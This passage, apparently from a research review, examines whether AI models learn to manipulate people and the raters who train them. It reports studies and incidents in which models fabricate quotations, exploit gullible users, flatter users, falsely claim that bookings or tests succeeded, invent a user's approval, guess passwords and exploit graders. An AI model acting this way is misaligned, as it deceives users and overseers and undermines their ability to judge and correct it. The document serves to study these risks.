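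The second figure shows that a model can start using such tactics when its only instruction is to convince someone. Because the researchers had still given it that hidden goal, the figure does not quite measure what the model does unasked.

More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, the model beat the cards on three of four measures, including willingness to sign a petition, both with and without instructions to manipulate, and the two versions did not differ significantly. In finance, where the model was most effective, both versions again beat the cards on three measures, and the instructions helped with only one of them, strengthening a belief that the participant already leaned towards. In health, where participants chose between two invented food supplements, the model without the instructions strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. With the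 instructions, it changed more people's minds than the other version or the cards.

The weak results in health may be due more to the studies than to people's good judgment. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Safety training may also have made the model less engaging on medical topics, where participants found it more repetitive. Results from India differed from British and American results on most measures, so a finding in one country is a poor guide to another.

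Some tactics seemed to backfire. Participants changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, though they did so more often when it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, the overall pattern fits the Oxford results. A model that used manipulative tactics more than three times as often was usually no more effective, as one would expect if people are persuaded mostly by ordinary argument.

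The studies compared the model with cards, not people, so they don't show whether it manipulates better than a human could. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's own summary of the research, also cautions that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

A model's willingness to persuade people of something harmful is separate from its skill at doing so. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, covers willingness. In August 2025, four leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost always tried when asked to argue for a conspiracy theory or one side of a controversy, but tried less often on plainly harmful topics. In later tests, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini models had become worse.

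### Google's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and these changes could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

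Google calls the threshold exploratory and does not quantify "substantially" in its definition, so people could argue afterwards about whether a model had reached it. Google also sets more specific alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the main one.

In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google concluded from a study of 610 British participants that the model had not reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than cards did on most measures, but the results were not close to the alert thresholds, and it did not improve significantly on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did use manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, even when its only instruction was to help a user reach a decision.

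Gemini 4 Argon, a newer Google model, is considerably more capable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes a chapter on harmful manipulation. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's summary of its main concerns. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching its thresholds for cyberattacks, for biological weapons, and for stealth and situational awareness. The summary does not list manipulation, which suggests that Google was less worried about it but does not show that Google had ruled it out.

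The entry on stealth may matter more for Cotra's warning than a verdict on manipulation would. Google's manipulation threshold is about people who misuse a model to influence others, whereas Cotra's Alex misleads its own evaluators, which requires it to understand its situation and avoid detection. Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness covers roughly these abilities. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro passed only three of eleven tests of situational awareness and one of four tests of stealth. Less than a year later, Google could no longer rule out that its newest model, Argon, was approaching the threshold. This falls far short of showing that Argon deceives anyone, but it weakens the explanation that models behave well because they are too weak to try deception.

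### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

A model can beat every human debater and still be unable to persuade a sensible person to do something ruinous. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that skilled humans are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. Computers far surpass people at chess because human calculation is so limited, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at persuading others to act against their own interests.

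The emphasis on people's own interests matters because participants in persuasion tests usually have little or nothing to lose, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. They also object that people often give to charity without any help from a machine. Both objections apply to the newer experiments. Participants lost nothing by changing their view of a policy, and those in the donation study could give away at most £1, which they had only just received. The debaters also worked alone and without prepared text, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind teams with tools.

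For opinions, however, trained humans were clearly not at the limit of persuasion. The AI shifted people's opinions about 50% more than elite debaters did because it could think and type faster than a person, an advantage much like the one computers have in chess.

A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people seldom knowingly act against their interests. The customers of a Ponzi scheme believe that they are making a good investment, so concern for their own money is part of what draws them in. If a model can make false claims that people don't notice, self-interest protects them only to the extent that they check. Most people do check more carefully when more is at stake. They sleep on the decision or seek a second opinion, and the effects in the Oxford study faded quickly, which suggests that waiting helps. But human fraudsters get past these defences fairly often, usually over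 weeks or months of contact. Nobody has measured what a language model could do with the same amount of time, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

The evidence therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's ceiling only weakly, because no experiment has tried to exceed it. The ceiling is a reasonable guess for a single conversation with someone who has a lot to lose, but it is much less reassuring for raters. A rater usually loses nothing by approving a wrong answer, so a model doesn't have to overcome the rater's self-interest to mislead them.

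### From crowd workers to wary experts

People who argue about whether "superhuman persuasion" has arrived often use the term for different abilities. The table lists these in rough order of difficulty.

| What the AI can do | Evidence so far | Who predicted or discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change strangers' opinions more than online workers can | Yes, by about 8 points in a short text conversation | Assumed by all the warnings |
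| 2. Change strangers' opinions more than trained persuaders can | Yes, by 4 to 6 points; no lead over coached debaters at human speed and length | Assumed by most of the warnings, though not by Kumar and Garrabrant |
| 3. Get people to give up small sums more effectively than professionals can | Yes, for up to £1, with no lasting effect on later giving | Not discussed separately |
| 4. Get people to act against their serious interests more effectively than skilled humans can | Untested | Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will not happen; Google's threshold is close to this level |
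| 5. Mislead experts who are checking its work | Outside the scope of these persuasion experiments | Kumar and Garrabrant, Bostrom and Cotra |
| 6. Control an informed, wary expert by methods the expert would not recognise | None | Yudkowsky |

Kumar and Garrabrant's scenario belongs at the easy end of level 5, since they worried only that bad designs would get past an auditor. Cotra's scenario, in which an AI called Alex passes every safety test, belongs at the hard end. Bostrom's AI also fools its engineers, although he says more about when it would stop cooperating than about how it would deceive them.

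A system could reach level 5 before level 4. For example, a coding model might hide a flaw from an expert reviewer without being able to change anyone's vote. A low limit on how persuasive models can be would therefore do little to keep them from reaching level 5.

Results at the first three levels do little to settle whether the warnings are right. Someone who expects AI to become a well-informed and honest adviser would also expect it to win arguments against debaters, so the results are about equally likely under either view. But they do limit how an advocate of the warnings can explain current models' good behaviour. She can no longer say that the models are worse than skilled humans at changing minds, though she can still say that they are too weak to control a wary expert.

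Direct evidence about levels 4 and 6 will be hard to get, because researchers can't ethically talk people into ruining themselves. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low for this reason, and King says DeepMind is still working out how to study even deeply held personal beliefs. Level 5 is easier to study. Researchers can give an expert a flawed piece of work, see whether the expert approves it, and explain the flaw afterwards, without harming anyone.

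## Whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead raters

The incentive claim is the easiest of the warnings' four claims to test on current models. If training on human approval rewards manipulation, researchers should be able to train a model on approval and see its raters get worse at judging it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and reported that the raters did get worse. A later review of their code found faults that undermine part of the result. Other evidence comes from experiments with simulated users and from an incident at OpenAI in 2025.

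### Three ways to score an answer

Wen and colleagues distinguish between true correctness, the rater's judgement, and the reward the model receives in training. Developers want correctness, but establishing it can take several experts with unlimited time, which is too expensive to do throughout training. A rater's judgement is cheaper but less reliable, because people in a hurry take shortcuts and tend to approve long, assertive or flattering answers. The training reward comes from an automatic proxy for the raters, usually a reward model, which inherits their weaknesses and has some of its own.

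A model can therefore get a higher proxy score by doing the task better or by exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Some of these mistakes do little damage. In an older experiment that Wen and colleagues cite, a model got high scores from a crude automatic measure for barely readable summaries, which any person could have rejected. Mistakes that the proxy shares with the raters are more dangerous. If the proxy scores confident arguments highly because such arguments won over past raters, they will probably win over the next rater too.

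The approval–correctness gap depends on how often the model is right and on two kinds of rating error:

approval − correctness = (1 − c) × f − c × m.

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, f is the share of wrong answers that raters accept, and m is the share of correct answers that they reject. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters accept 40% of the wrong ones and reject 30% of the correct ones. Wrongly accepted answers then make up 20% of the total and wrongly rejected ones 15%, so the gap between approval and accuracy is 5 points. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters accept 65% of them, the gap grows to 17.5 points even though the model is no better at the task.

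Training can also turn a slight bias in the raters into a large change in the model. Developers usually fit a reward model so that the difference d between two answers' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. They then train the language model to earn reward, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its original behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the model giving the first answer rather than the second by e^(d/β).

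Suppose raters prefer a misleading answer to an honest one 55% of the time, which makes d about 0.2, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the misleading answer by about 7.4, so a model that used to choose it 10% of the time would now choose it about 45% of the time. If the raters instead preferred the honest answer 55% of the time, the misleading answer's share would fall from 10% to about 1.5%. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, but the example shows why advocates worry about small biases and why skeptics can expect the same process to make models more honest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data tilts the reward and thereby changes behaviour, in the case of models that agree with their users too readily.

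### Raters who tried harder and did worse

Wen and colleagues tested models on question answering and programming. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark, 34 on average. Both models had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and were far smaller and weaker than today's leading models.

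The researchers trained the question-answering model in two separate runs. One used a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. The other used a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever a program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This crude proxy correlated with human ratings almost as strongly (0.59) as the raters' ratings correlated with one another (0.63).

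Human raters then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Share of raters' verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that raters accepted |
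|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the runs. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, and treats this as an example of training that jumps to a persuasive style instead of moving gradually towards the truth. False acceptances rose by as much as 24.1 points for questions and 18.3 for programs. Wen and colleagues calculated these figures from problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases come from wrong answers becoming more convincing.

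In the run that used the specialised reward model, raters misjudged more than half of the answers after training, which is worse than chance. Their error rate also rose by much more than their approval rate. If the share of correct answers stayed about the same, raters must have rejected more correct answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

The raters did not put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes per question both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the run, made more errors after training. The evidence is weaker for programming, where there were only ten raters and the result was barely statistically significant.

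The raters' comments help explain their mistakes. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, whereas the trained model argued consistently for whichever answer it chose. The trained model also invented more convincing evidence. It made up quotations full of dollar figures in an argument about the economics of academic publishing, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Its programs became harder to read, and raters who couldn't follow them had to rely on their own tests. One such program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it was easy to read and the rater caught the error.

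Making up quotations to support a wrong answer clearly manipulates raters, but nothing the models did required superhuman ability. The programming model also didn't need a detailed model of humans, because two easy tests replaced the raters throughout its training.

### A model trained on the right answers

To test whether any further training makes a model more convincing, Wen and colleagues also trained the same models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptances increased much less than they had with the proxy rewards. Advocates of the incentive claim would predict these results.

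The comparison is easier to interpret for programming, where raters became more confident and better calibrated. In question answering, training rewarded only the model's chosen answer, not its explanation. The explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often marked themselves as unsure, which counted as disapproval. Rewarding clear explanations of correct answers might have made the model both more accurate and more persuasive.

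Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that detects patterns in a network's internal activity. Other researchers had used a similar probe on a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger. Given one sound and one flawed program, that probe would rank them correctly 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two easiest tests, even after they modified the probe to improve its performance.

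"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concluded that planted deception is a poor benchmark for deception that arises by accident. The probe may also have failed because there was no deception to find. A model that has learned to write programs that pass simple tests may contain no record of which programs are wrong. The probe's failure therefore doesn't support the idea that the model knew it was misleading anyone, but it is bad news for developers who hope to catch such errors with a lie detector.

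### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the study but ended up disputing it. When they ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

The code had cut each passage to roughly a tenth of its usual length before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a much stronger model, whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. The language model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward models had no way to recognise it, but training could still reward arguments for sounding right.

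Chandna and colleagues repeated the run that used the general reward model, giving both models the whole passage. This required a newer language model that could handle longer texts, which they also had reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The decline in the original study may therefore have depended partly on the older model or on how the researchers prompted it.

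Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited what the models saw, because real raters don't have time to read long documents either. This partly justifies never showing the passage to the reward model, but it is a poor reason to withhold most of the passage from the model answering the question. Wen and colleagues had not mentioned either limit in the paper, and had presented the training as standard practice.

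These faults make the question-answering results much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. Nobody on either side would expect a model to learn the truth from a reward that can't detect it, so the results are about equally likely under both views. Advocates can reply that this is exactly the situation they fear. Cotra's human evaluators would be judging research they could no longer follow, much like a reward model without the passage. The original result fairly illustrates that extreme case, but it gives no reason to expect such conditions.

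The criticism is limited because Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three runs and did not ask people to judge the results. They therefore can't say whether the wrong answers that remained, 28% of the total, had become more convincing. If raters accepted 45% of wrong answers before training and 70% after, roughly as in the original study, the improved accuracy would still reduce the number of wrong answers accepted from about 23 per 100 answers to about 20. Advocates and skeptics could each cite that outcome, because users would be slightly better off but raters would be much worse at catching the remaining errors.

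The programming result is more credible, though nobody has repeated it with the flaws corrected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a much smaller share than in question answering. The limit of 384 tokens per program may also have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read, so some of what looks like a way of getting past raters could be a way of saving space. A skeptic can also object that the researchers wrote this reward themselves, so the run tests a simplified imitation of human approval.

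Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They call this "clearly true" in theory and say it has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they question how much of the effect appears in ordinary training on paid raters' judgements. One of them, Micah Carroll, had already helped run separate experiments on user feedback.

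### One gullible user in fifty

Companies would like to train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing and reflect what customers enjoy. Users who give this feedback act as untrained raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what such training might do. They used simulated users because deliberately exposing real people to the resulting models would have been expensive and hard to justify ethically.

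The researchers started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which its makers had already trained to be safe. In each round, it talked to many users played by another language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers then trained Llama to make the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations more likely and the worst-rated sixteenth less likely.

Within a few rounds, the model had learned to do things its safety training discouraged. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users to drink, gamble or steal if they wanted to hear that. When a booking system failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it avoided admitting the failure by asking whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

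At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit, and gave the model a short profile of each user. Encouraging everyone's bad habits would annoy the other users, so the model could do best by telling the two groups apart. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

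The model could learn which users to exploit from a cue unrelated to human weakness. The original profiles described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up with equal numbers of each type, the profiles differed only in favourite colour. The exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When the profiles gave no clue and both types began with identical messages, the model had to use the conversation to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and in 20% of those with the others.

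Kumar and Garrabrant feared systems with a good model of human psychology, but here a correlation with a colour was enough to find such people. The errors in the last experiment suggest that a richer model of humans might help a system find them when no convenient label is available.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% exploitable users. The trained model could match the original's results without recognising that it was being tested, because the tests contained hardly anything like the situations in which it had learned to misbehave. This supports a weak version of the concealment claim, in which harmful behaviour goes unnoticed without any plan to hide it.

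Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data. The model's scores on the standard tests improved, but it remained almost as harmful. They also had another model discard harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead talked users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

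Williams and colleagues looked for intent by having one of the trained models write out its reasoning privately before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often planned to deceive people for their own benefit. In rare cases it wrote openly harmful motives. The researchers did not conclude that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer. They suspected that training had taught it to rationalise whatever earned reward. The training had not involved any written reasoning, so the harmful behaviour did not depend on such reasoning.

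The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated. The researchers instructed a model to play people who reward bad advice, and the booking system in the experiments failed far more often than a real one would. The results show that a model can find and exploit a small group of bad raters if one exists, but they don't show how many real users would reward such advice. The results on targeting also don't apply directly to paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer and so can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share.

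A skeptic can say that the models did what their rewards trained them to do, and that developers should follow Pope's advice to avoid rewarding bad actions. Advocates can answer that a company with millions of users can't check whether one in fifty of them is rewarding something harmful.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI soon provided an example with real users. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people excessively. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".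 On 28 April, OpenAI began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI blamed its training rewards, which now included one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update's changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's relationship with ChatGPT would develop over time.

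*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's standard tests before releasing the update found nothing wrong, but that some human testers said the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI had asked them to look at tone and style but hadn't told them to watch for sycophancy. It had also tried the update on some users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it.

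This episode is evidence that users' approval can mislead a developer as well as reward a model. The uneasy testers were right, although the measure based on users' approval suggested otherwise. The model used no superhuman ability and needed little information about its users beyond the fact that people like praise. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had a plan.

It is less clear whether this was rater manipulation. Someone who clicks thumbs-up because a compliment was pleasant has accurately reported enjoying it. The rating becomes distorted if the user takes the compliment as an honest assessment of, for example, a business idea and rewards the model for good advice. OpenAI did not publish figures that separate these cases or show how often the model's advice was sound. Its explanation is also weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only one reward, because the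 company was diagnosing its own mistake after making several changes at once.

Skeptics can point out that users noticed the problem within days and the company reversed it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". Skeptics can therefore see the incident as a quality control failure of the kind that later versions correct. The flattery was also so obvious that it counts against the concealment claim for this model. Advocates can accept all of this and still point out that the flattery passed the company's checks before release.

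### Newer models and other graders

Sycophancy continued after the April update. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research showing that models trained with RLHF tend to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Human preferences partly explain this, since raters in a dataset collected by Anthropic were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In studies from 2025, models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and took either side of a moral conflict depending on who was describing it.

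Most of this work measures how often models give way to users, which differs from the approval–correctness gap. A model can be agreeable without becoming better at getting wrong answers past a careful rater. The work also doesn't establish how much of the behaviour comes from training on approval, since models learn from much human text in which people flatter one another. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examined a related behaviour, pretending to comply with harmful requests. It compared six models trained by imitation or on preferences and found no significant difference.

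Developers now rely less on human raters. Some use another AI model as the judge, and for mathematics and code they can often reward answers that a program has checked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that the problem persists in a different form under both methods. A model trained on an AI judge's approval learns to satisfy that judge, whose preferences only approximate human ones. A model rewarded for correct final answers has less incentive to argue for wrong ones, but it may still guess or invent the reasoning it presents for its answer.

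Skeptics welcome rewards that a program can check, because these weaken the link between misleading people and earning reward in some of the tasks where models are improving fastest. Advocates worry more about work that no program can check, such as strategic advice or judgements about whether a research plan is safe, where the reward still depends on the opinion of a person or another model.

None of these later works repeats Wen and colleagues' human evaluation on a newer model, so they don't show whether the gap between approval and correctness has grown or shrunk. Greater capability could shrink it, because a model that is better at a task can more easily earn approval by being correct, as the jump to 72% accuracy illustrates. It could also widen the gap if the remaining mistakes are the ones that a rater with three minutes is least likely to find.

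## Whether the absence of large-scale rater manipulation counts against the warnings

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a deployed language model that systematically manipulated its raters as a strategy, meaning that it worked out how to distort their judgement and did so across many kinds of task. The nearest known cases are the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, which showed no sign of a plan, and the misleading models that Wen and colleagues trained only for research.

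Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, contains some direct evidence. Automated monitors searched the company's internal use of the model, including test transcripts. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they checked, the model had worked around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, it needed a user's approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation of the user approving. The monitors found no long-term strategic deception. But they did not search customers' conversations, and a company that finds rater manipulation might not publish it. Large-scale rater manipulation is therefore absent only from public reports, and there are at least five possible explanations for that.

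| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Models are still too weak | Models fail when researchers ask them to mislead careful people, and manipulation appears as they improve |
| Raters matter less in training | Models exploit the programs and AI graders that now set their rewards, and mislead people mainly where opinion still decides |
| Developers caught early cases and corrected them | Companies' records contain such cases, and the rates fall from one version to the next |
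| Manipulation is happening unnoticed | Independent checks find errors that raters approved, and outsiders find problems that companies missed |
| The theory is wrong | Approval stays close to correctness even in strong models trained on ratings |

### Are models too weak, or are raters less important?

Even Wen and colleagues' small models learned to get more wrong programs past their raters, so models' weakness can't explain a complete absence of rater manipulation. It better explains the absence of deliberate, sustained manipulation of experts. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run fake social media campaigns over several simulated weeks. In a campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, it scored 29.5 out of 32, compared with 24 for Mythos 5. But Claude models played the targets. Anthropic called its result "inconclusive" because a test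 on simulated people can't establish whether a model can change a person's beliefs over a long period without their noticing, which is part of the company's threshold for harmful manipulation.

Current models can notice that they are being graded, an ability that a strategy of pleasing graders would require. Early in Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about a grader in most of its long coding tasks, even though the prompts hadn't mentioned one. By the end of training, the rate in alignment-related tasks was only about 5%, and Anthropic thinks that most of this reasoning did not lead the model to exploit the grader. Still, someone defending the warnings can no longer explain the absence of large-scale rater manipulation by saying that models don't know they are being graded.

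A model has less reason to mislead raters if their opinions have little effect on its training. Anthropic still pays workers to choose between outputs, but does not say in its description of the training how much those choices count. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*) found no meaningful change in this description when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Human ratings therefore still affect training at one leading company, but outsiders can't tell how much.

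Models do exploit automatic checks, as this explanation predicts. While Mythos 5.1 was learning to use a computer, some of its tasks began with a login page but no password, and training accidentally rewarded it for guessing. When Anthropic later tested Mythos 5.1 and other production Claude models, all of them tried to get login details every time. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, planted files containing the answers in a range of difficult tasks. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, leading models took such shortcuts in 48.2% to 81.5% of trials, depending on the model, but nobody had told them not to.

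An advocate would expect the same models to exploit raters if raters decided their rewards. A skeptic can correctly reply that guessing a password doesn't require misleading anyone, so these results don't directly show rater manipulation. But they do make it harder to argue that training seldom finds strategies its designers didn't intend.

### Have developers fixed the problem?

Some of Anthropic's figures suggest that developers are catching and reducing dishonest behaviour. During training, the company used an automated classifier to find cases in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the rate of these cases fell from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. In separate tests, Mythos 5.1 flattered users less than earlier models did and less often falsely claimed to have finished work.

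However, the classifier flags only clear-cut lies, so the rate would fall even if models were only learning to lie more subtly. Anthropic also released a model that still guessed passwords, although its staff had noticed the habit fairly early in training. They removed the faulty tasks only from future training runs. When they examined all the computer-use tasks, they found that about half either rewarded cheating or gave the model an accessible way to cheat. The company had originally tested these tasks with weaker models that couldn't find some of the ways to cheat.

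If developers have been catching and correcting rater manipulation, then training did reward it, as the incentive claim predicted, but the manipulation was easier to find and fix than some advocates expected.

Large differences between companies' models fit the view that good training can prevent much of the problem. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited scoring flaws in 0.8% of tests, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. This counts against the idea that models inevitably cheat more as they become more capable, but less against Cotra's warning, which was about companies that take only basic precautions. The tests also measured cheating on tasks, and a model that never cheats on tasks might still write misleading arguments for a person to judge.

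### A false explanation that nearly worked

A reviewer's mistake in November 2026 illustrates how manipulation could go unnoticed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a cheating benchmark on Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The model seemed almost never to cheat. An automatic grader had flagged some of its answers, but peralice skimmed them, read the model's explanations, and thought the grader must have bugs. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, which concealed what its solution was doing.

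For a while, a false explanation led a knowledgeable person to distrust a correct grader. That is close to rater manipulation, although it doesn't show that the model planned to fool anyone. peralice calls the work "very tentative" because it took only a couple of days. The explanation eventually failed because a careful reader could compare it with the code.

Anthropic found a similar case in an early version of Mythos 5.1. The model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs, but it had no way to run code. A tool that translates a network's internal activity into English suggested that the model internally represented the experiment as invented. The translation could be wrong, but the report was certainly false, and a user who trusted it would have had no reason to run the test themselves.

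People notice some deception. Digi24's *Cât de periculoasă poate fi IA când învață să înșele* reports that user-reported incidents of AI deception rose fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026, according to a study funded by the UK AI Security Institute. This rise is weak evidence that models became more deceptive, since heavier use or closer attention could also explain it. But the reports suggest that if a popular model misled people often and clumsily, some of them would say so.

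### How much the silence is worth

How far the silence should change anyone's mind depends on three probabilities. Let t be the chance, if the warnings are right, that some model has already passed the threshold at which it would manipulate raters on a large scale. Let n be the chance that people would notice and report this if it happened. Let a be the chance of a false alarm, meaning a mistaken report of such manipulation, if the warnings are wrong. The likelihood ratio of silence is then

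(1 − t × n) / (1 − a).

Suppose t is 0.3, n is 0.6 and a is 0.02. The ratio is 0.82/0.98, or about 0.84, so by Bayes' rule someone who gave the warnings a 50% chance of being right should lower this to 46%. If t and n are both 0.8, the ratio is 0.36/0.98, or about 0.37, and the belief falls to 27%. (The formula ignores false alarms in the case where the warnings are right, but including them would change these results by less than a point.)

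These numbers are only illustrations, but the formula shows why people disagree about whether the silence is reassuring. Because it multiplies t by n, a low value of either makes silence nearly uninformative. Even someone certain that the threshold had been passed would lower a 50% belief only to 48% if people would notice a tenth of the time.

The formula also makes inconsistent arguments easier to spot. Advocates who say that today's models are already skilled deceivers can't then say that no large-scale rater manipulation has been reported because the models are too weak to deceive anyone. Similarly, skeptics can't dismiss company tests as worthless and then cite them as evidence when they find no manipulation.

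Silence can make the warnings less likely to be right while making it more likely that they are right and manipulation is already happening unnoticed. In the example where t and n are both 0.8, the chance of the latter starts at 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 8%, and rises to 12% after silence. Confidence in the warnings as a whole still drops by almost half, mostly because silence rules out manipulation that people would have noticed. That drop distinguishes this reasoning from the kind Spee described among the accusers of witches.

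Multiplying the ratio by itself for each year that passes would overstate the evidence. Five independent years at 0.84 would lower a 50% belief to about 29%, but the years aren't independent. If people missed manipulation last year because they had no good way to find it, they will probably miss it this year for the same reason. Another year without reports of manipulation is better evidence if models have become much stronger or detection methods have improved.

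### Checking answers independently

One way to estimate n is to audit raters' verdicts against independently established correct answers. Wen and colleagues did this with reading questions that three to five people had answered without a time limit. The auditor counts how many wrong answers raters approve under normal conditions, before and after training.

The audit works only if the correct answers don't depend on the model or on the raters' weaknesses. An expert who checks a long report by reading the model's summary of it may make the same mistake as the rater. This is an example of the loss of independent audits described in Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models*.

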